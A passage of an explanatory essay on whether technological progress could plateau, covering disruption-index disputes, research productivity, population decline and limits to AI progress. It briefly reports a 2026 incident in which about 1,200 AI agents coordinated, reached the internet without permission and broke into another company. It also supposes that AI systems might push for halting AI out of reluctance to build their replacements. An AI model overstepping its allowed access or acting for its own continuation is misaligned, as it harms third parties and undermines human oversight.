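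Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that Holst and colleagues used worse data than the original study. The open database contains about three times as many works without references as Web of Science, the commercial database used in the original study, partly because it includes editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the sampled papers, 48 also appear in Web of Science, and 45 of those have their references properly recorded there. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence about Web of Science. Park and colleagues also ran their critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, on the original data. They still found that the disruptiveness of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

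Both sides can be largely right about papers. The original averages fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so a fall of 0.082 is about a fifth as large. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes in citation, but it suggests that disruptiveness, as the index measures it, has declined far less than the 2023 headlines implied.

For patents, the corrected decline may be smaller still. The original study left out references to patents from before 1976, which made many patents from around 1980 appear to have few predecessors. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) restored those references. According to heise online's *Measurement error*, this lowers the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, and the score falls only to 0.04 by 2005. The number of highly disruptive patents rose. Park and colleagues' reply reports a fall of 0.155 for patents,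 but it uses the original patent data, so the missing references may inflate that figure.

### Does the index measure innovation at all?

Even with perfect records, the score can drift downwards for reasons unrelated to originality. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that it falls as the volume of research grows. As researchers publish more papers and add more references, someone is more likely to cite one of a given paper's sources. If R in the example rises from 3 to 13, the same paper's score halves to 0.15. According to The Economist, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

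Larrègue and Gingras (2026) found odd results in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* when they ranked countries by the share of their papers with a positive disruption score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suspect that the index reflects local citation habits.

In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight versions of the index on 10.7 million papers, including several hundred linked to honours such as Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. On average, the standard version scored an honoured paper higher than a randomly chosen other paper only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Citation counts did so 95% of the time. The test is harsh, since prize committees also reward consolidating work like Kohn and Sham's, but it gives little reason to trust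 the index to identify great discoveries.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of them apply similar indices to overlapping databases, so they could share the same errors. The best evidence for a real decline comes from the studies that don't use citations. These compare the text of patents, the features of cars and mobile phones, or Japanese woodblock prints, and they also find a decline. Some young fields are exceptions, including AI research after 2014 and fetal surgery.

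Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, conclude that the exchange in *Nature* has not settled the matter, partly because Park and colleagues were not allowed to share the Web of Science records needed to check the result. On present evidence, the average paper has probably become somewhat less disruptive, but nobody has shown that breakthroughs are running out.

### From a slowdown to a plateau

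Lindsey distinguishes economic stagnation from an end to technological progress. Lindsey writes that stagnation is already a "clear and present danger" in rich democracies, and that slow growth is probably the best they can manage for the foreseeable future. An end to progress seems far from imminent, unless a catastrophe wrecks civilisation. Progress could even lower GDP per person. If cheap drugs slowed ageing, people would live longer, healthier lives and spend far less on treating the diseases of old age.

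A fifty-year slowdown in some countries is weak evidence for a permanent, worldwide plateau. By Gordon's figures, American output per hour still doubled between 1970 and 2014. Even from 2007 to 2019 it grew 1.5% a year, about 1,500 times the rate at which output would rise by only a tenth in 10,000 years. Gordon also compares recent growth with that of an exceptional century, and growth can fall a long way from a record high without approaching zero. A worldwide plateau would also require China, India and every other country capable of research to stop advancing, and the troubles of Britain and Italy give no reason to expect that.

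The slowdown would be stronger evidence of a permanent plateau if its cause were bound to keep getting worse. Mismeasurement need not get worse, governments can repeal regulations, and delays end. A shift to services pulls average growth down towards the growth rate of the slowest sector, which stays above zero unless that sector stops improving. Of the six causes of declining dynamism that Lindsey considers, only diminishing returns to research look like a hard limit.

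## Are new ideas getting harder to find, and can growth run out?

The United States puts more than twenty times as much effort into research as it did in the 1930s, yet its technology advances no faster. Some economists conclude that research has diminishing returns because ideas are getting harder to find. Others think ideas are as plentiful as ever and that something else is holding back growth.

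One of the equations in this dispute can produce a permanent plateau, though neither side predicts one. Whether it does depends mostly on how many people do research, and that number could fall if the world's population starts to shrink, which may happen within decades.

### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple piece of accounting:

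growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and it now takes 4,000 to produce the same 2%, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

To count researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it includes spending on laboratories and equipment. It also allows for the possibility that the best people go into research first, because a less talented recruit earns less and so counts as less than one full researcher.

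An "idea" here means a percentage improvement. An invention that raises output by 1% counts the same in a poor economy as in a rich one, although it adds far more goods in the rich one. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

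The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted, because chip companies also work on other things. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each firm's R&D that matches its share of semiconductor patents, the fall is 8-fold, while a broader count gives 26-fold. A more serious worry is that the records might omit early firms that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to include these firms, and they estimate that Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

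Research productivity has also fallen in other fields, by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. Yields of the main American crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009 while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, according to the magazine Asterisk.

New fields, such as electricity after steam and gene editing after the semiconductor, have not kept research productivity steady across the American economy, though in principle they could do so even if it fell in every individual field. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold, and research productivity, measured as total factor productivity growth per researcher, has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the extra effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

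National figures on research effort could mislead because a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each might not have changed. But the studies of chips and crops follow single products and also find large increases in effort, so explaining away both results would take two separate explanations.

### Counting patents instead

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly, so anything that keeps a good invention from spreading looks like unproductive research. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds that farmers do not buy. Yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

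Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore ask separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow when they patent more. Their data cover nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, and the patents each one received.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. A firm that spent 10% more on R&D typically obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s.

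More patents could just mean more trivial patents, so Fort and colleagues also measured quality by counting citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to R&D spending, although breakthroughs surged around the internet boom and then fell sharply.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied manufacturers and publicly traded companies. Fort and colleagues also find that, among publicly traded companies, patents per R&D dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But invention has moved outside these groups, with manufacturers' share of patents falling from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

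The link between patents and growth has not weakened either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. These correlations may not be causal, since a thriving firm may both patent more and sell more. But the growth not explained by a firm's patents, size and age has fallen since the early 1990s, and by the end of the period it was back to about its level in the late 1970s.

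Two other groups of economists also doubt that ideas are getting harder to find, for different reasons:

- Ando, Bessen and Wang studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reproduces, the returns to R&D have risen sharply, but its results go out of date faster. Each firm's research works well, and then a rival's research makes it obsolete.
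- Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) found that patent applications per unit of research labour have trended upwards by about 1% a year. They think the scarce input is research equipment.

### Do the two findings conflict?

They conflict less than their titles suggest, because a patent count measures a number of ideas and Bloom and colleagues measure a percentage.

Suppose a country has 1,000 inventions and 100 researchers, each of whom adds one invention a year. The stock of inventions grows by 10%. Later the country has 4,000 inventions and 200 researchers, who still add one each, so the stock grows by 5%. Fort and colleagues' measure is unchanged, because each researcher still produces one invention a year. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity has fallen by three-quarters, because twice as many researchers produce half the growth rate.

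Fort and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which predict that more R&D brings more patents but not that the stock of patents grows at a faster rate. They add that the national stock has grown at a faster rate over the period, which does not fit the example, so some real disagreement remains.

Fort and colleagues adjust R&D spending for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjust it for skilled wages, which have risen faster. If Fort and colleagues used wages instead, their measure of research effort would grow more slowly and patents per unit of effort would rise even more, so the different adjustments don't explain why the two groups disagree.

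Researchers disagree about what causes the shared decline in growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests that growth has slowed because ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to others, the labour supply grows more slowly, and large companies use political connections to hold back competitors. Governments could address at least some of these causes.

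But the shared decline could also have happened because the typical new idea became less useful to firms other than the inventor's. Those firms, which copy an invention or build on it, may get most of its value. If they now get less, each firm would still profit from its own patents while growth fell across the board. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, though they suspect that companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. The data make it unlikely that American firms have become worse at inventing things to patent, but new knowledge may still be contributing less and less to the whole economy, which is the possibility that matters most for a plateau.

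### The idea production function

Economists describe how research adds to technology with an idea production function. A common version is

growth rate of A = a × S × A^(−b)

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, a is a constant for how effective they are, and b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, they never get harder, and a fixed number of researchers produces the same growth rate for ever. If b is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that one researcher produces to an eighth.

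The equation is easy to solve with one trick. When A grows by 1%, A^b grows by about b%. It follows that A^b rises each year by b × a × S, however much people already know. In other words, A^b keeps a running total of all research. Counting from today,

(A/A0)^b = 1 + b × g0 × E

where A0 is today's level of technology, g0 is today's growth rate, and E is all the research done since today, measured in years of work by today's researchers. Everything then depends on how E grows. The examples below use a b of 3, which fits the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, and initial growth of 1% a year.

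**If the number of researchers grows exponentially, technology grows at a steady rate.** For growth to stay constant, S and A^b must rise at the same pace. A^b grows b times as fast as A, so technology's growth rate is the growth rate of S divided by b. With b = 3, steady growth of 1% a year requires 3% more researchers every year. If technology grew faster than that for a while, ideas would become harder to find faster than the number of researchers rose, and growth would fall back to 1%.

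**If the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate falls toward zero but technology rises without limit.** Each year adds one year of research, so E equals the number of years, t, and (A/A0)^b = 1 + b × g0 × t. After 1,000 years this is 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 31. Technology is then at the cube root of 31, or about 3.1, times today's level. The first doubling takes 233 years, and each later doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

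**If the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate h, technology reaches a ceiling.** With a decline of 1% a year, future research adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which never exceeds 100. All the research that anyone will ever do amounts to a century of work by today's researchers. In general E approaches 1/h, and the ceiling A* is given by

(A*/A0)^b = 1 + b × g0/h

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 1 + 3 × 0.01/0.01 = 4. The cube root of 4 is about 1.59, so technology stops advancing about 59% above today's level.

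| Number of researchers | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | After 1,000 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 2.7 | 22,000 | None |
| Constant | 1.6 | 3.1 | None |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.59 |

The growth in the top row cannot last, because a research workforce that grew by 3% a year for 1,000 years would end up about 10 trillion times as large as it is now. In this model, growth at a constant percentage must therefore end eventually, even if nothing goes wrong. That would be a slowdown rather than a plateau. With a constant number of researchers, it would take about 30,000 years for progress to become so slow that technology rose by less than a tenth over the next 10,000 years.

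The bottom two rows look alike for the first century, as did the two slowing economies compared earlier. In this case, though, people could find out whether a ceiling lay ahead by counting researchers.

### How far to trust the equation

The value of b is the weakest part. Economists estimate it by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of technology, which equals b when growth is steady. For computer chips, the figures above give 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the whole economy. Chip research got less productive so quickly mainly because the industry did so much of it. Fort and colleagues object that economists can always make the equation fit by choosing a different b for each industry and period. They also point out that nobody has directly shown that growth falls because the stock of knowledge has risen.

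*Should-Read*, a short post from the think tank Equitable Growth, questions why constant percentage growth should be the standard. A society might be content if technology improved by the same absolute amount every year. In the equation, a constant number of researchers achieves this when b is 1. But when b is 3, even the absolute improvements shrink, and a researcher adds only a quarter as much once technology has doubled. If the estimate is roughly right, ideas are getting harder to find by either standard.

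Another objection is that progress has accelerated over the long run. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, points out that if ideas get harder to find, progress should have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. The post concludes that people also get better at finding ideas, and that this usually outweighs the growing difficulty. Under the equation, hunter-gatherers instead made slow progress because there were very few of them. Better technology fed more people, who made more discoveries. That cycle depends on richer societies having more children, and today they have fewer.

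The equation also includes no maximum level of technology. Its prediction that technology rises "without limit" assumes that a pattern from the past century or so will continue forever, but nature may well impose a limit that does not show up in that pattern.

Uncertainty about b matters much less if the number of researchers shrinks. With a decline of 1% a year, the ceiling is 1.6 times today's level if b is 3, 2 times if b is 1, and 2.7 times if b is 0. Even if Fort and colleagues are right that ideas are not getting harder to find, a research workforce that shrinks forever can make only a limited number of discoveries.

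### Jones's empty planet

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, worked out this result in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022). Most models of growth assume that the population is constant or rising. Jones asked what happens if it falls. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and many countries are below that. The 2019 United Nations figures he used were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

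In Jones's model, everyone has some chance of coming up with ideas, so research effort rises and falls with the population. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person levels off at 60–90% above today's. The lower figure comes from the calculation above. The higher one applies if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that losing some of them does less damage. Jones uses the name Empty Planet for this outcome, in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero.

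Society might escape by paying people to have more children, but in the model it has to act in time. If it waits until technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy ends in the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas an extra child might contribute are worth less than the cost of raising the child. This time limit depends on Jones's assumptions about what people value, so a later society that wanted a larger population for other reasons could still have one.

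Better education would not be enough either. In an interview with Stanford's business school, where he teaches, Jones said it was hard to imagine one highly educated person making up for "a billion people that contain Einstein and Edison and Jennifer Doudna".

The economist Samuel Kortum was less troubled by the prospect. In slides on *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), he imagined the last million people on Earth and wrote "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us", the figure when b is 0. He also asked whether population size is the key to technological progress. The American record gives some reason to doubt it, at least over a century. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while the population less than tripled, because the country put a growing share of its resources into research.

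Jones (2023) finds that much of American growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources, such as rising education and a growing share of investment going into ideas, which cannot rise for ever. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites an estimate that these sources account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth. As they run out, growth would depend increasingly on the number of people.

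The Empty Planet is an unusual plateau because it does not last. If a population of eight billion declined by 1% a year, nobody would be left after about 2,300 years. In Bostrom's scheme, that is human extinction rather than permanent stagnation. If the population instead stabilized at some lower level, the number of researchers would again be constant and technology would have no ceiling. For example, if the number of researchers fell by 1% a year until a tenth remained and then held steady, technology would pass the 59% mark after about 330 years and reach three times today's level after about 8,000.

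The model needs another assumption to produce a permanent plateau with people still living on it. One possibility is that societies forget. If people lost 0.1% of their knowledge each year, a constant number of researchers would raise the level of technology only until new discoveries added 0.1% a year. With a b of 3 and discoveries initially adding 1% a year, technology would level off permanently at about 2.2 times today's level. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that the technology of isolated Tasmania declined over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. Technology might also stop advancing if the population became too small for research to pay, since an inventor with few customers earns little.

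### Hanson's long pause

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, uses similar reasoning to make a forecast in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. He argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, so innovation "grinds to a halt" when the economy shrinks. A reader objected that innovation would only slow down, because people keep innovating as long as there are people. That is true in any particular year, but if the economy keeps shrinking by a constant percentage, the total amount of future innovation is limited, just as total research is in Jones's model.

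In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates that total. Suppose the world economy has been doubling every D years and then starts halving every H years. Everything it produces from then on, for ever, equals what it would have produced in T more years of normal growth, where

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson takes D to be about 24 years. If women have about 1.5 children each, the population halves every 60 years, and Hanson assumes that the economy does too. This makes T about 43 years. Hanson adds 30 years of growth before the decline starts, for a total of 73 years. Other birth rates give totals between 58 and 92 years. The world would therefore get roughly 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, and then very little.

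The formula treats the change from growth to decline as instant, which Hanson says makes the estimate too generous. It also makes a bigger assumption, that innovation follows the size of the economy. Another reader thought that innovation had mostly made population growth possible, rather than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth as many people.

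Hanson expects the pause to be temporary. *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* describes a decline that begins in about 40 years and lasts several centuries, until groups with high birth rates have repopulated the world.

### Ways to avoid the ceiling

**High-fertility groups.** A small group that keeps having many children eventually outnumbers a large population that does not. Suppose such a group makes up 0.1% of humanity and doubles every 25 years while everyone else declines by 1% a year. After about 180 years, the world population has fallen by two-thirds and the group makes up half of it. After about 250 years, the population is back to its original size. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, as a possible example.

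This works only if the children stay and have large families themselves. Overcoming Bias notes that many young people leave groups like the Amish, and that the groups most likely to keep growing are those that isolate their members from the surrounding culture. Isolation may also keep them out of research. Hanson expects such groups to discard many modern values and innovations, so the number of researchers could recover long after the population does. Still, the ceiling exists only if the population never stops declining, and even a very small group can end the decline if it keeps growing.

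Many people who could have become researchers never had the chance because they grew up in poor countries or were women. *For Our Posterity* notes that Jones counts untapped talent in China and India among the forces that could raise growth. Bringing these people into research would help a great deal, but only once. If the world quadrupled its number of researchers tomorrow and the number then shrank by 1% a year, technology would still level off, at about 135% above today's level instead of 59% without the increase.

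**Machines that do research.** The researchers in the equation can be machines. A fixed number of them, replaced as they wear out, would remove the ceiling, however few people were left. Technology could again grow at a steady rate for as long as the number of machines kept growing. Jones names AI as one way living standards could keep rising while the population falls.

Hanson agreed that human-level AI would prevent the pause but thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build it in time. That judgement now looks too pessimistic, since AI systems already do some original research and the population has not yet begun to fall. However, machine researchers solve only a shortage of ideas. If Fort and colleagues are right that something else is holding back American growth, many more ideas may raise growth less than the equation predicts.

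## Could AI itself stop improving?

If machines can do research, technological progress could continue even with a shrinking population. But if AI levels off before it can do most of the research, progress would again depend on the number of human researchers. They would still carry on with the tools they had, so an AI plateau would not stop technology by itself.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes two ways AI could level off. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, by which they mean able to threaten humanity's survival. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful. They have in mind a period of a few thousand years. Under this definition, AI could keep getting cheaper and more accurate for centuries and still count as having plateaued, as long as it never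 became able to threaten humanity's survival.

### Barriers in the science

The phrase "more intelligent than a human" may have no clear meaning, because intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language and creativity, and gains in each may not add up to a greater whole. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's answer that a machine could at least think human thoughts a trillion times faster. They also point out that millions of human-level systems could be as dangerous as one superintelligence. Such systems could similarly drive invention, since the idea production function depends on having many researchers and none of them has to be superhuman.

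A more practical argument concerns the limits of today's methods. Some researchers argue that language models will not learn to plan just by getting larger, that the supply of human writing to train them on is running out, and that models learn badly from text written by other models. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these problems may matter for decades but are unlikely to matter for millennia.

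*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts a general version of this reply from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. This assumes that a successor always turns up. Fisher and Severini also describe a similar, earlier extrapolation by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

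Cappelen and colleagues think a technical plateau is unlikely, mainly because models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, and because AI that helps design better AI could speed up its own improvement. Critics have disputed both reasons, and the evidence on each has changed a good deal since Cappelen and colleagues wrote.

### Research that people ban or abandon

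A ban could cover only systems more capable than today's, or all machine learning, or even computer programming. The narrowest ban gives up the least, but governments would have to enforce an unclear boundary. They might enforce a ban by treaty or by controlling the specialised chips that large models need, and a taboo like the one against human cloning might help.

The obstacles to halting AI development are mostly political. Many decision-makers do not believe that AI threatens humanity's survival. Those who believe it does still want the profits, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder it becomes to give up the next version. Each developer also keeps the gains from going ahead while everyone shares the risk, so a developer that stops alone loses those gains and still faces the risk from its rivals' systems.

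Cappelen and colleagues see three ways past these obstacles. People might conclude on reflection that the technology is too dangerous, or rulers might ban it to protect their own position. AI systems might themselves persuade people to stop, perhaps because they do not want to build their own replacements. Or an accident might frighten governments into agreeing to stop, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the age of airships and reactor accidents held back nuclear power. Airships are a weak precedent, because aeroplanes were already replacing them. Deadly accidents also do not always lead to bans, since cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their precedents has held a technology back for a thousand years.

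An AI accident in 2026 did not stop development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. A far worse accident might have a different effect. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused the 2026 accident, but it was small compared with the disasters they have in mind.

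Research could also stop because investors lose interest. This is easier to imagine than a worldwide ban because it requires no treaty, but it is also easier to reverse because anyone with money can restart the research.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate their method with sample probabilities. One imaginary reader gives a technical plateau a 10% chance and a cultural plateau a 20% chance if no technical plateau occurs, which makes 28% for either. Another, who has more confidence in bans, says 5% and 30%, which makes about 34%. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs.

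### Chips, electricity and money

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call larger scale the central driver of AI progress over the past decade. Since 2010 the computing power, or "compute", used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year. Under scaling laws, the patterns that link scale to performance, each further step of improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before. When compute stops multiplying, the gains from scale slow down.

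Spending on AI will have to stop growing at its present rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of estimates from a research institute that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If that spending kept growing about fourfold a year, as it is now, it would exceed the world's annual economic output within six years.

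Epoch AI explained in 2025, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, why growth in AI computing power might slow. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time, and investors want to see what the last round earned before they pay for the next. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

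There was little sign of this by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when the forecast came out. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

The supply of AI chips is now a closer limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Total supply is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If these companies' compute quadruples each year, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production. That would be a marked slowdown, but growth of 2.5-fold a year is still far from a standstill.

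Electricity has not stopped the expansion so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the record power capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that the trends in compute, data, energy and investment could continue to the end of the decade. It identified the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown as investors changing their minds, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power.

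Customers, at least, want more AI than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator as use of its coding assistant surged. Investors could still lose confidence, since heavy use does not guarantee a profit.

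In theory, data is the tightest limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have found a partial substitute, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from whether it succeeded. This works well in mathematics and coding, but the shortage remains where no program can judge the answer.

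### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is much bolder than the claim that AI will keep improving. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that growth will then keep accelerating through many rounds of self-improvement. Fast growth often slows, as the world's accelerating population growth did after a well-known 1960 model implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

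Thorstad starts from the burden of proof, since such an extraordinary claim needs unusually good evidence. Research also gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Adjusted for inflation, regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. There are physical limits too, and the transistors on the best chips are already only about ten atoms across. Finally, enormous increases in computing power have produced modest gains in performance. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

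Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, he noted that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, produced a computer where others would have produced nothing. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of the field, when easy discoveries remained. Bostrom's argument depends on intelligence becoming easier to improve as it rises. He supported this with the steady doubling of computer power under what he took to be roughly constant effort, but Bloom and colleagues found that the effort grew 18-fold.

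### Why diminishing returns may not be enough

The best reply accepts that ideas get harder to find and asks whether the supply of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty. In the idea production function, the growth rate is a × S × A^(−b). Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

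A × A^(−b) = A^(1 − b)

As A rises, growth speeds up if b is below 1 and slows down if b is above 1. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, but returns to research diminish whether b is 0.5 or 3. If b is 0.5, each researcher contributes about 71% as much growth as before, so growth speeds up by 41%. If b is 3, each contributes an eighth as much, so growth falls to a quarter of its former rate.

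Chan and colleagues express the condition using r, the returns to research effort, which is 1/b in this simple version. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three subfields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, or a b of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. These estimates are consistent with a b of about 3 for the whole economy, because b differs greatly between fields.

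Several things could slow or stop AI's improvement. AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. A training run can also take three months or more, however clever its designers are. And the estimates of r rest on little data and simplified models, so Thorstad's complaint about the evidence is still partly justified.

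His argument from chess is weaker than it looks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured as the odds of winning, so every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly while its strength grows exponentially, and neither is obviously the right measure of progress. The same problem applies to claims that intelligence is growing exponentially.

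If Thorstad is right about all of it, AI will improve without exploding, which is compatible with centuries of further progress. A plateau requires a ceiling, and the equation contains none. Ord regards the missing ceiling as a quirk of the equation's simple form, and lists places where a real explosion might level off: the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, the best neural network may be far below the best possible program, and training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge. An explosion might also stall early because of flaws in the AI that began it. The shortage of researchers would return if AI stalled near today's level, but there would be plenty of them if it stalled far above human ability.

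### What AI did in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is over how much of the idea came from the AI agents, but they still completed a proof that people had sought for decades.

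In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by building a counterexample, which passed computer proof checkers, as the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

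Progress was also rapid in less celebrated work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on its own research and development, which show that AI did 1% of the work by itself, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. Measured by how long they take people, these tasks grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every three months.

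Anyone who expected AI to level off by 2026 was wrong. Progress so far is especially strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models could not carry out long chains of original reasoning. It is weaker evidence about where progress will eventually stop, because growth towards a ceiling can show little sign of slowing until late. On the S-shaped curve that Ord uses as a model, a system that has reached a tenth of its final level is still growing at 90% of its original percentage rate.

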